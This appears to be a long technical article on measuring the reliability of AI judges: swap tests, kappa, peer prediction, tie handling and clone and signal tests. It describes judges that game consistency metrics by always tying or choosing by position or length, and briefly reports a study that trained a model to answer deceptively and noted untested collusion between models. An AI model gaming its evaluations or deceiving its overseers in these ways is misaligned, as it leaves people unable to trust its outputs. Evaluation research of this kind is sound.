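| Qwen3-235B | 9.8% | 1.49 | 33.1% | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 2.16 | 43.6% | 6.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 3.41 | 57.3% | 8.87 |
| Graduate students | 14.5% | 2.24 | 33.2% | 6.52 |
| Always-tie judge | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| First-slot judge | 100% | 15 | 100% | 15 |

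According to the paper's abstract, Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 both fail in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but that figure is accurate only for Gemini. The human figures aren't quite comparable with the others because different students judged the two orders of each pair. Some of the instability in the human figures is therefore disagreement between people.

The always-tie judge gets a perfect score because Sage's main prompt offers a tie as the third option. The first-slot judge scores badly because Sage keeps the verdicts from the two orders separate instead of merging them into a tie. This judge contradicts itself on all 15 pairs, and each contradiction takes one change to fix.

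The second metric mostly repeats the swap test, although it appears to measure a failure to form a ranking. Every pair on which the two orders disagree needs at least one change, so the number of changes is at least 15 times the instability. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on the hard set, that minimum is 3.75 of the 4.08 changes. Across all 13 models, it accounts for 89% to 98% of the changes on the hard set.

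Feng and colleagues argue that Sage can substitute for a test of accuracy. They reason that correct verdicts always fit a ranking, so a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of changes needed to make its verdicts fit one. This is true, but for the always-tie judge the minimum is zero, even though the judge could make as many as 30 errors per question. They also found that, across the 13 models, the two metrics had rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.88 with error rates on RewardBench 2, and about 0.80 and 0.79 with those on the adversarial part of LLMBar. These correlations are strong, but they describe how those 13 models behaved with these prompts and wouldn't hold for a judge that had learned to tie.

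One of Sage's more practical findings has the same gap. When judges first wrote criteria for each question and applied them to every pair, instability fell by 16.1% and the number of changes needed by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that judges otherwise shift their criteria from pair to pair. That may well be right, but a judge could also improve on both metrics by declaring more ties once its criteria were fixed, and the two scores alone aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

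## Statistics that correct for chance agreement and count the ties

Sage's metrics and the ordinary swap score count only contradictions, so a judge that calls everything a tie gets a perfect score on both. Neither accounts for how often a judge would agree with itself without reading the answers. Statisticians usually correct for the same problem between two human raters by subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

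### Cohen's kappa

Jacob Cohen introduced the best-known correction in 1960:

*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement depends on how often each verdict occurs. If a judge ties on 90% of its calls in each order, two unrelated calls will both be ties 81% of the time. Kappa is negative when agreement is worse than chance.

In a swap test, kappa compares the content verdicts from the two orders. The answers need names that work across all the pairs, and the safest way to assign them is to toss a coin for each pair and call one answer X and the other Y. The possible verdicts are then X, Y and a tie. The coin matters more than it might seem. The judge that is right 80% of the time and never ties agrees with itself on 0.68 of pairs, and chance agreement is 0.50, so its kappa is 0.36. But if X were always the better answer, this judge would say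 X on 80% of its calls in either order. Chance agreement would also be 0.68, and kappa would be zero. (Something similar could happen by accident if X were always the answer from the stronger of two models.)

For the coin-tosser that ties nine times in ten, observed and chance agreement are both 0.815, so kappa is 0. In general, if a judge commits with probability *q*, is right with probability *a* when it commits, and makes its two calls independently,

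*kappa = q(2a − 1)² ÷ (4 − 3q)*

Kappa rises with *q*, so such a judge can't improve it by tying more often, as it could with the raw swap score. The 80% judge's kappa drops from 0.36 to 0.07 if it ties on half its calls. Because of the square, a judge that picks the *wrong* answer 80% of the time also gets 0.36, as kappa still measures consistency.

For a judge that always declares a tie, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, so kappa is zero divided by zero. This result should be reported as "no evidence". Reporting a 1 would be misleading, because a judge that never varies its verdict gives no information about whether it would vary it for a good reason.

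Krippendorff's alpha uses the same idea but starts from disagreement:

*alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance*

Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two runs, and it can treat a 4 and a 5 as closer than a 1 and a 5, which is why Norman and colleagues used it for their repeat tests. Like kappa, it is undefined when the verdicts never vary and unstable when they hardly vary. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. It calls all 100 ties in one order, but in the other it calls 99 ties and picks one winner. Agreement is 99%, but alpha and kappa are both exactly 0. If the judge had picked the same winner in both orders on that one pair, both would be 1. Because a single pair can make this much difference, any report of kappa or alpha should include the counts of each verdict.

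Kappa can also seem too low for a good judge. Suppose a pass/fail judge errs on 4% of good answers and 4% of bad ones, independently on each call. Two calls on the same answer then agree 92% of the time. Kappa is 0.85 if half the answers deserve a pass but 0.51 if 95% do, although the judge's error rates are the same. Statisticians call this the *kappa paradox*. It is another case of the restricted range problem, so kappas from different sets of answers are not directly comparable.

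### Paying for reports that nobody can check

Economists and computer scientists met the same problem in *peer prediction*, the study of how to pay people for reports that nobody can verify, such as whether a restaurant was noisy. If a scheme pays two raters whenever their reports match, both can earn the maximum by always writing "noisy", without visiting any restaurants.

The problem is hard to avoid when raters judge only one item. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof for two raters answering a single yes-or-no question. If a payment rule based only on the raters' reports makes honesty a stable choice, another stable pair of strategies always pays them more while their reports reveal nothing.

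In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh solved this problem by using several items. Two raters gain a point if they agree on one item, and lose a point if one rater's report on a second item matches the other's report on a third. They don't know in advance which items determine the bonus and which determine the penalty.

This example adapts one from Shnayder and colleagues to restaurant reviews. Both raters call restaurant B noisy, so each earns a bonus of 1. Anna called restaurant A quiet, while Ben called C quiet and D noisy. Anna's report on A matches one of Ben's two other reports, so the expected penalty is 0.5 and each rater earns 0.5 on average. If both had written "noisy" every time, the bonus and the penalty would both be 1 and they would earn nothing.

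For a swap test, the judge's calls in the two orders take the place of the two raters, and the pairs of answers take the place of the restaurants:

*score = agreement on the same pair − agreement across different pairs*

With many pairs, agreement across different pairs is chance agreement, so this score is the numerator of kappa. The table shows both statistics for several judges, with the names X and Y assigned by coin toss.

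| Judge | Same pair | Different pairs | Score | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, never ties | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Tosses a coin, ties on nine calls in ten | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ties | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Always picks the first slot | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| Always picks the longer answer | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Ties on 95% of pairs, picks the longer answer on the rest | 1 | 0.904 | 0.096 | 1 |

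The always-tie judge now gets an ordinary zero. In fact, any pair of raters scores zero on average if even one of them ignores the items. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that for yes-or-no reports, if honest reports tend to agree, honesty pays more than any other strategy except one in which both raters swap the two labels. (That exception corresponds to the judge that reliably picks the wrong answer.)

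With more than two possible reports, the guarantee can fail. If one rater gives an essay a 1 out of 5, another rater is more likely than usual to give it a 1 or a 2. The raters can then score higher by reporting 1 whenever they think the grade is a 1 or a 2, and by merging other neighbouring grades in the same way. Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. The condition that rules it out held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with four or five. So a pointwise judge trained to maximise this score on a five-point scale might learn to use fewer than five grades.

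Their solution, the *correlated agreement* mechanism, rewards any two reports that tend to occur together, so a 1 and a 2 count as a match. No strategy beats honesty under this mechanism, and raters who ignore the items always earn less. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives a condition under which honesty is strictly best when the other rater is honest: no two reports may have the same set of matches. The five grades meet this condition if each grade matches only itself and its neighbours.

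### Peer prediction with language models

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, apply the idea to written text. They show a model two responses and ask whether both come from the same source, for example whether they summarise the same article. Half of the comparison uses real pairs and half uses responses to different sources. The score is

*share of real pairs recognised + share of mismatched pairs recognised − 1*

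Two vague summaries look alike whether or not they are about the same article, so vague writing scores close to zero. A model that always answers "same source" also produces a score of zero, because it gets all the real pairs right and all the others wrong.

The experiment covered ten kinds of material, including translations, summaries and peer reviews. About 30 agents per task wrote responses. Some were told to do the task faithfully, possibly in a different style, and others to distort the content or make little effort. The new score clearly separated the two groups on all ten tasks. When the same model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which response was better without a reference text, it clearly separated them on only four tasks and favoured the distorting and low-effort agents on three. The method was weakest on peer reviews, where it was barely better than chance at identifying individual pairs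 of faithful responses.

An agent could still raise its score by copying as many details from the source as possible, useful or not. Robertson and Koyejo didn't test an agent that deliberately did this.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, replace agreement with prediction. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is, before and after seeing another's. The model whose answer helped with the prediction earns

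*log probability after seeing its answer − log probability before*

They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The expert had only 135 million parameters and no special training. Choosing the preferred answers with an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

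The baseline here is the probability the expert assigns to a reply before seeing another model's, rather than a rate based on answers to other questions. If every model gave the same stock reply, that reply could earn a high score, because an expert that first assigned it a low probability would assign it a much higher one after seeing a copy. The paper's theorems cover models that deceive independently but not models that collude, which Qiu and colleagues leave to further research.

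Both studies score the models that write the answers. The same subtraction works on a judge's verdicts, as in the table, but has the same weakness.

### What remains after the correction

The last judge in the table ties on 95% of pairs and still has a kappa of 1. It bases its verdicts on the length of the answers. Kappa shows that the verdicts depend on something in the answers, but that can be length alone. Shnayder and colleagues discuss this limit for human raters, who may do better by coordinating on some easy feature than by reporting what the designer wanted to know. One remedy they mention is to check a random fraction of the reports against the truth.

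A judge can get a high kappa just by tying on the same pairs in both orders. The judge that ties on the same half of the pairs in both orders and picks a winner at random on the rest agrees with itself on 75% of pairs. Chance agreement is 37.5%, so its kappa is 0.60. The judge that is right 80% of the time has a kappa of only 0.36, even though the tying judge can't tell which answer is better. The tying judge's kappa falls to 0 if we count only the pairs where it picks a winner in both orders.

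Comparing different judges doesn't solve the problem either, because they may share the same bias. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the researchers ignored the shared errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) reports that when all twelve judges in one analysis chose the same answer, the human voter agreed with them only 60.6% of the time.

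### Counting how often the judge commits

A report on a pairwise judge should therefore give its tie rate next to its kappa. Computing the tie rate requires no labels, and it distinguishes the judge that ties on 95% of pairs from one that always picks a winner.

If correct verdicts exist for some of the pairs, there is a better comparison. It plots the share of winners that are correct against the share of pairs on which the judge names a winner, and is usually called an *accuracy–coverage curve*. Here are three points on the curve for the 80% judge, assuming that all its calls are independent:

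| When the judge's winner counts | Pairs with a winner | Winners that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| After one call | 100% | 80% |
| If two calls agree, one in each order | 68% | 94% |
| If four calls agree, two in each order | 41% | 99.6% |

All three rows describe the same judge. Someone who saw only the last column might think the third was far better, when it has merely become more cautious. A fair comparison between two judges uses the same coverage. If one judge commits on 41% of pairs and is right on 95% of those, while a second always commits and is right on 80%, the second may still be better. The way to find out is to take the 41% of pairs on which the second judge is most confident and see how often it is right there. Its confidence could come from the probabilities it assigns to its verdicts, or from how often it repeats them. (Real curves will usually rise less steeply than this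 one, because a judge's errors tend to recur when someone repeats the question.)

The trivial judges are easy to recognise on such a plot. An always-tie judge has no curve, because it never names a winner. The coin-tosser stays at 50% however rarely it picks one. The judge that picks the longer answer on 5% of pairs produces a single point at the far left, and the point's height depends on how often the longer answer is better.

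Another way to equalise coverage is *forced choice*, a prompt that doesn't allow ties. If the always-tie judge then guesses at random, its kappa is 0, and if it always picks the first slot, its kappa is −1. But if it chooses by length, its kappa is 1, so forced choice prevents only one form of degenerate consistency.

Forbidding ties also has a drawback, because a judge can no longer rate two answers as equally good. One compromise is to allow ties at first and then ask about the tied pairs again with ties forbidden. If the forced verdicts are no better than chance, the judge couldn't tell the answers apart. If they are mostly right, it had a usable preference that its ties didn't show. This was true of GPT-5, which gave some answers tied scores but did well on the same answers when it compared them directly.

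### How ties distorted the scoring of translation metrics

Researchers in machine translation dealt with many of these problems before AI judges became common. They score translations with programs called *metrics*, and an annual competition ranks the metrics by how well their scores match human ones. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) reanalysed the 2022 competition and showed that the ranking depended heavily on how ties were treated. Human raters had given tied scores to 53% of the English–German translation pairs, mostly because both translations were free of errors.

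The competition used versions of *Kendall's tau*, a correlation that looks at every pair of translations and counts how often the metric and the humans rank them in the same way (*C*) or the opposite way (*D*). The simplest version is

*tau = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)*

One version of the statistic leaves out all ties, so a metric that tied on every pair except one, and got that one right, would score a perfect 1. Another version counts each of the metric's ties as an error whenever the humans had a preference. Breaking every tie at random can then only help, because about half the guesses will be right. Deutsch and colleagues calculated that this would raise the correlations of two metrics by around 0.5 to 0.6, without adding any information about the translations.

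The most serious loophole involved undefined correlations. The organisers calculated a correlation for each source sentence and averaged the results. If a metric gave every translation of a sentence the same score, the correlation was undefined and the sentence dropped out of the average. A metric could therefore improve its result by tying on the difficult sentences. Deutsch and colleagues demonstrated this by sorting the scores of a metric called Metric-X into a few wide bands. Its average correlation rose sharply, while the average covered fewer sentences.

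This had affected real results. A metric called MaTESe appeared to beat Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, but its average covered only 773 sentences, while Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296. The same error could occur in a study of AI judges that averages kappas over topics or prompts and drops the undefined ones without reporting it.

Deutsch and colleagues proposed a plain accuracy measure instead:

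*accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + ties predicted correctly) ÷ all pairs*

It is never undefined, but it is unfair to metrics that produce long decimals and so almost never tie exactly. *Tie calibration* corrects for this by trying many thresholds, treating two translations as tied if their scores differ by less than the threshold, and keeping the threshold that gives the highest accuracy.

Suppose a judge gives 4.4 and 4.3 to two equally good versions of the tilt answer, and 1.2 to the distance answer. Without a threshold, it gets two of the three pairs right but wrongly ranks one good answer above the other. With a threshold of 0.2, which tie calibration would choose, it gets all three right. With a threshold of 5, it ties everything and gets only the pair of good answers right.

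These are results for English–German, with each metric's rank among 18:

| Metric | Pairs it ties | Tau used in 2022 | Tau with ties as errors | Accuracy after tie calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.7% | 0.270 (4th) | 0.381 (1st) | 0.605 (1st) |
| MaTESe | 71.9% | 0.281 (2nd) | −0.459 (16th) | 0.582 (4th) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 69.6% | 0.322 (1st) | −0.367 (15th) | 0.573 (6th) |
| Constant score | 100% | 0.000 (17th) | −1.000 (18th) | 0.534 (18th) |

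GEMBA-GPT-4, which asks GPT-4 for a score, is an early AI judge. It came first or fifteenth depending on the formula.

The constant score, which ignores the translations, is this study's trivial judge and has an accuracy of 0.534. No metric can score lower after calibration, because calibration can always set a threshold large enough to make everything a tie. The best metric is only 7 points above the constant score, so its accuracy should be reported with this baseline.

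The threshold may not work on new data. For English–German, the best threshold from one year's data worked almost as well on the other year's, but for Chinese–English it didn't, probably because humans tied 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022. Deutsch and colleagues also note that a threshold doesn't produce a ranking, because it can create indifference violations.

Later research on AI judges has treated ties in different ways. Xu and colleagues fixed their tie band in advance instead of fitting it to human ties. Norman and colleagues' exact-match measure gives a judge no credit for recognising a tie.

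### JuStRank's measure of decisiveness

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) use "decisive" in a different sense in *JuStRank*, a study of judges that rank whole systems. They tested 48 combinations of judge and scoring method on answers from 63 systems to 500 prompts. For each pair of systems, they calculated how often the judge scored one system's answer higher than the other's, and compared this *win rate* with the one from human votes on Chatbot Arena.

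Some judges exaggerated the differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B typically preferred it more than 90% of the time. Gera and colleagues summarise this in one number, *alpha* (unrelated to Krippendorff's), by fitting an S-shaped curve that converts human win rates into the judge's. At an alpha of 1, the two rates are equal. An alpha of 2 turns a human win rate of 80% into about 90%, and an alpha of 0.5 turns it into about 70%.

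Judges with a higher alpha tended to rank the systems better, with a correlation of 0.55. Extreme win rates make it easier to tell from a few answers which system is ahead. They don't necessarily mean that the judge is overconfident, because the human votes come from many people with different tastes, which pulls their win rates towards one half. The judge may also be relying on a feature that strong systems share, such as style. Gera and colleagues couldn't determine which explanation was right.

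Alpha doesn't measure how often a judge picks a winner, because the win rates leave out ties. A judge that tied on 95% of the prompts and chose the stronger system on the rest would have a win rate of 100% for every pair of systems, and so an extremely high alpha. Judges that chose from five verbal grades, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good", had some of the highest alphas, but they also produced more ties than judges that scored from 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B called most answers comparable to those of a fixed baseline system when it compared the two. To know whether a judge avoids verdicts, a reader needs its tie rate as well as its alpha.

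### Checking a judge against a few labels

When some correct labels are available, sensitivity and specificity can expose a constant judge. For a judge that passes or fails answers, *sensitivity* is the share of good answers it passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers it fails. An always-pass judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, and an always-fail judge has the reverse. A judge that passes 70% of answers at random has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 whenever the verdict doesn't depend on whether the answer is good. Subtracting 1 from their sum gives *Youden's J*, which is 0 for these judges and 1 for a perfect one. Robertson and Koyejo also use this score.

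The same two figures can be computed for pairwise judges by counting a pair as "good" when the better answer is in the first slot. For DeepSeek-Prover, the near-constant judge of mathematical proofs, they were 94.9% and 9.8%. These add up to 1.047, so its verdicts carried almost no information about which proof was correct.

The sum matters in practice because researchers use it to correct a judge's results. If a judge passes a share *p* of a model's answers, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* estimates the share that are really good as

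*corrected share = (p + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)*

For a constant judge, this is zero divided by zero, as is the kappa of an always-tie judge, and no correction can recover the true share.

A nearly constant judge is more dangerous, because the formula still returns a number. About 92.5% of the feedback on students' programs was valid. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid feedback and rejects 25% of the invalid feedback would accept 94.4% overall, and the correction would recover the true 92.5%. But if a small labelled sample gave a sensitivity of 94% instead of 96%, the corrected share would be 102%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected far more of the invalid feedback, the same two-point error would give 97.7%, which is about half as far from the true share.

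The number of labels required rises steeply as the sum of sensitivity and specificity approaches 1. If both equal *s*, the paper shows that the corrected estimate is reliably less biased than the raw one once the number of labels exceeds roughly 2*s*/(2*s* − 1)². That is about 3 labels when *s* is 0.9, 30 when it is 0.6 and 2,550 when it is 0.51. A precise estimate requires more labels. With a specificity of 0.7, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a raw pass rate of 30%, a confidence interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200.

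## Tests on identical answers, close answers and answers that clearly differ

Sensitivity and specificity expose an always-pass judge because they score it separately on good answers and bad ones. A judge that can declare ties should likewise be scored separately on two kinds of pairs. In a *null pair*, the answers are equally good, like two copies of the tilt answer, and the judge should declare a tie. In a *signal pair*, one answer is known to be better, like the tilt answer against the distance answer, and the judge should pick the better one.

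A judge that ignores the answers can't both declare ties on null pairs, where neither answer is better, and reliably pick the better answer on signal pairs, where one is. Suppose it names a winner on a share *q* of its calls, whatever the pair. It then errs on a share *q* of null pairs. If it judges every signal pair in both orders, the slot it picks holds the better answer half the time, so it is right on a share *q*/2 of those calls, which is at most 50% even if it never declares a tie.

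| Judge | Ties on identical answers | Correct on signal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always ties | 100% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin, ties on nine calls in ten | 90% | 5% |
| Always picks the first slot | 0% | 50% |
| Ties if the two texts are identical, otherwise tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |
| Picks the longer answer, ties if the lengths are equal | 100% | depends on how often the longer answer is better |

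The last two rows show that identical answers make weak null pairs, because a program can recognise two copies of a text without judging either. Most of the evidence about a judge therefore has to come from the signal pairs, and it helps to include some null pairs in which the two answers look different.

### No false preferences, but too many ties

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on the same 102 questions. Dark current is the small current that a light sensor produces in total darkness, and here it means a preference between two identical answers. The questions came from RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that sets correct answers against incorrect ones. Usami and colleagues took 17 questions from each of its six groups, which cover facts, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions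 with several right answers.

For each question, the clone test showed the judge two copies of a correct answer. The signal test showed it the same correct answer next to an incorrect one, in both orders. The correct and incorrect answers differed in length by at most 20 words, which made it harder for the judge to do well just by preferring longer answers.

Each judge worked under two prompts. The neutral prompt told the judge to pick the better answer, or to call a tie if the two were "substantially equivalent". The strict prompt allowed a winner only if one answer had a "material quality advantage", and asked for a tie if the evidence was insufficient. To pass the clone test, a judge had to show with 95% confidence that it picked a winner on fewer than 5% of clones. To pass the signal test, the lower confidence bound on its share of correct verdicts had to be at least 0.75, with ties counted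 as failures.

| Judge and prompt | Winners on clones | Correct on signal pairs | Lower bound | Ties | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 of 204 | 0.779 | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 of 204 | 0.539 | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 of 204 | 0.833 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 of 204 | 0.745 | 14 | 28 |

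Both judges failed the signal test under the strict prompt. The clone test alone would not have revealed this, because all four of its results were perfect. Qwen3.6 fell short of the signal test's threshold by 0.005, which Usami and colleagues sensibly treat as a lack of proof that the judge is useful rather than proof that it is useless. Qwen2.5 fell short by a wide margin, with ties on a third of the pairs.

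The extra ties weren't well chosen. Under the strict prompt, Qwen2.5 gave 48 fewer correct verdicts and 19 fewer wrong ones (and one unreadable reply). So the verdicts it gave up had been right about 72% of the time, compared with 83% for all the winners it picked under the neutral prompt. If the ties had replaced its least reliable verdicts, that 72% would have been closer to 50%. The strict prompt didn't help Qwen3.6, which gave more wrong verdicts as well as more ties.

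### Equal answers in different words

An earlier, smaller experiment in the same paper used a quality ladder. Each of its 10 tasks had five requirements, and an answer on the third rung, for example, met the first three. A null pair was two differently worded answers from the same rung, and a signal pair was two answers from different rungs, one to five requirements apart.

When a judge names a winner on a null pair, swapping the answers shows what kind of preference it has. It may pick the same answer both times, which points to something in the content. It may pick the same slot both times. Or it may commit in one order and tie in the other. The share of calls on which it names a winner is

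*false preference rate = same answer twice + same slot twice + ½ × winner in one order only*

The last term has a half because only one of the two calls names a winner. There were 60 null pairs:

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | Winner in one order only | Tie twice | False preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
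| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

The first two judges have almost the same false preference rate for different reasons. An ordinary swap test would separate them, at 3% and 45%, but it would credit Qwen2.5-14B with 27 successes on pairs where it should have tied. (Perhaps it shouldn't have. The two answers met the same requirements, but one may still have been better written.)

Llama seems to ignore the content of the answers on these pairs, but it picked the better answer on 61% of calls when the gap was one requirement and on every call when the gap was five. The two Qwen judges were right on 100% and 94% of calls at a gap of one, and on every call at a gap of five. A judge can choose by position when the answers are equal and still recognise a large difference, so its verdicts on null pairs alone don't show that it always ignores content.

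All three judges called a tie on all 40 clones of ordinary text, but Llama named a winner on all 80 calls where both answers were empty or contained only spaces. Pooling the two kinds of clone would give Llama a false preference rate of 67%, most of which is unrelated to how it judges real answers.

### A higher threshold or a loss of sensitivity

The strict prompt may have made Qwen2.5-32B tie so often because the model required stronger evidence before naming a winner, or because it became worse at telling the answers apart. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people perceive faint stimuli, treats these as separate quantities. Cacioli (2026) explains in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that *sensitivity* is how much the evidence differs between when a signal is present and when it is absent, in units of the noise. The *criterion* is the threshold that the evidence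 must cross before the observer responds. Rewarding people for caution should move the criterion, while dimming the stimulus should lower sensitivity.

*The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes how an observer compares two stimuli. The observer's impression is the difference between the stimuli plus some noise. The observer answers "first" if the impression falls below a lower threshold, answers "second" if it falls above an upper threshold, and is undecided if it falls between them.

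The invented judges below use this model. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, the thresholds are symmetrical, and the evidence averages zero on equal answers.

| | Original judge | Higher threshold | Lower sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average evidence for the better answer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Evidence needed to name a winner | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Correct on signal pairs | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong on signal pairs | 0.1% | below 0.01% | 2% |
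| Names a winner on equal answers | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Correct when the quality gap is twice as large | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

Raising the threshold and losing sensitivity both cut the share of correct verdicts from 84% to 50%, so signal pairs of one size aren't enough to distinguish them. In the other rows, raising the threshold removes most of the false preferences on equal answers and barely lowers accuracy on large gaps. Losing sensitivity leaves the false preferences unchanged and lowers accuracy on large gaps too. A better prompt may be enough to lower a threshold, but a judge that can't tell the answers apart probably needs replacing.

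In the main study by Usami and colleagues, the clones couldn't show whether the strict prompt raised the judges' threshold for stating a preference, because the judges had no false preferences to remove even under the neutral prompt. The ladder results look very much like the effect of a higher threshold. The strict prompt cut Qwen2.5-32B's false preference rate on equal answers from 25.8% to zero, but it also cut the model's correct verdicts at a gap of one requirement from 94% to 50%, with ties taking their place.

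The strict prompt may still have made the judge less sensitive. Fitting the simple model to the neutral figures gives a sensitivity of about 2.7, and the same value fits the strict figures well. But a judge with an actual false preference rate of almost 5% could also show no false preferences in 60 pairs, and in that case the strict figures imply a sensitivity of only about 2.0. So the judge may have lost no sensitivity, or it may have lost about a quarter. Usami and colleagues also leave the question open, because they tried only two prompts, with few gap sizes under the strict one, and showing that sensitivity stayed the same would take a test designed for that purpose. An earlier version of their paper claimed that the strict prompt caused no loss, but they withdrew the claim.

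With the strict prompt in the main study, Qwen2.5-32B lost 42 correct verdicts in one answer order and only 6 in the other. If the prompt had raised both thresholds equally, the effects should have been similar in both orders. One threshold seems to have moved much further than the other, although the researchers can't rule out an effect of the sequence of calls or a change in the serving software.

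This is a reason to analyse the two orders separately, as García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana recommend for human observers. They also recommend letting observers say they are undecided. If people have to guess, their habit of guessing "first" or "second" becomes hard to separate from what they perceived. In their simulations, allowing three responses gave more accurate estimates than forced choice. A tie option therefore does no harm to a test of judges, provided the researchers record the ties and the order.

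A setting that should move only the threshold may have other effects too. Cacioli tested this for temperature by having three small models answer factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials in total. Higher temperatures shifted the threshold as predicted, but they also made the models' own probabilities better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The answers also got worse, and one model's accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%. Rewriting a prompt changes even more of what a judge works with, so there is little reason to assume that it moves only the threshold.

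### Pairs of programs and later judges

Programs make better null pairs than prose because one can check whether two programs do the same thing. Usami and colleagues built 96 small tasks, each with a reference program, an equivalent program written differently, and a faulty one. They ran the programs on every permitted input, 51,960 in total. The equivalent programs always agreed with the reference programs, and each faulty program failed at least once.

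Three newer judges, Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-super, compared the programs under a neutral and a strict prompt. Both prompts told them to judge correctness and ignore style, length and efficiency. All three tied on every clone, and on every pair of equivalent programs in both orders and under both prompts. They also picked the reference program over the faulty one often enough to pass the signal test every time. Qwen3.8 was right on 96.4% of calls under the neutral prompt and 95.3% under the strict one, and gpt-oss-120b was right on every call under both.

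This result is much stronger evidence of judging than a perfect score on a clone test, because a judge that only recognised identical texts would have failed on the equivalent programs, and one that always declared a tie would have failed on the faulty ones. However, the tasks were simple and came from only eight templates.

A follow-up on 32 of the tasks added a third program that the judge could see but not choose. Qwen3.8's ties on equivalent programs fell from 100% to 86% under the neutral prompt, while its correct verdicts on signal pairs rose from 92% to 98%. Testing only signal pairs would have shown the improvement but missed the drop in ties. The judge picked winners more often on both kinds of pair, which suggests a lower threshold for picking one, but the third program also gave it new information for its comparison. Adding the third program had no effect on gpt-oss.

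Did the newer judges pass because they were better, or because programs are easier to compare than prose? To find out, Usami and colleagues gave two of them the original 102 questions:

| Judge and prompt | Winners on clones | Correct on signal pairs | Lower bound | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, neutral | 0 of 102 | 90.7% | 0.868 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8, strict | 0 of 102 | 89.7% | 0.858 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, neutral | 2 of 102 | 89.2% | 0.853 | 12 |
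| gpt-oss-120b, strict | 0 of 102 | 86.8% | 0.824 | 15 |

The strict prompt hardly mattered this time. The earlier failures evidently came from how particular judges responded to that prompt, which doesn't affect every model the same way. The neutral gpt-oss judge passed the signal test but not the clone test. It picked a winner in 2 of 102 clones, which is only 2%, but the upper confidence bound is 6%. With two false preferences, the test would have needed at least 124 clones to show a rate below 5%.

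A test should count unreadable replies separately from ties. In 211 of its 612 replies, the model Devstral Small 2 wrapped its verdict in formatting that broke the required format, and Usami and colleagues gave it no score. Counting those replies as ties would have made the judge look cautious on identical answers and indecisive on answers that clearly differ.

A good average can also hide a weak group of questions. In a larger run on 485 new questions, another Qwen model had no false preferences on clones and was right on 86% of signal calls under the neutral prompt and 80% under the strict one, so it passed both tests under both prompts. But on the group about precise instructions, it was right on only 59% under the neutral prompt and 38% under the strict one. To build this group, Malik and colleagues added constraints to ordinary requests, such as answering without the letter *u*, and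 took all the answers to a question from the same model so that they would otherwise be similar. The strict prompt tells the judge to treat small differences in wording as ties. If most of the judge's failures on this group under the strict prompt were ties, it may have been following the prompt, because an answer with one forbidden letter can look nearly as useful as one without.

### What a tie costs

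Counting every tie on a signal pair as a failure is a choice. If a person looks at each tied pair afterwards, a tie costs a few minutes. If a program has to pick one of several drafts, a tie is about as bad as a coin toss. Usami and colleagues therefore propose an equation that lets users set their own prices. Leaving out unreadable replies, and setting the cost of a wrong verdict on a signal pair to 1, it is

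*expected loss = c × F × false preference rate + (1 − c) × (wrong rate + T × tie rate)*

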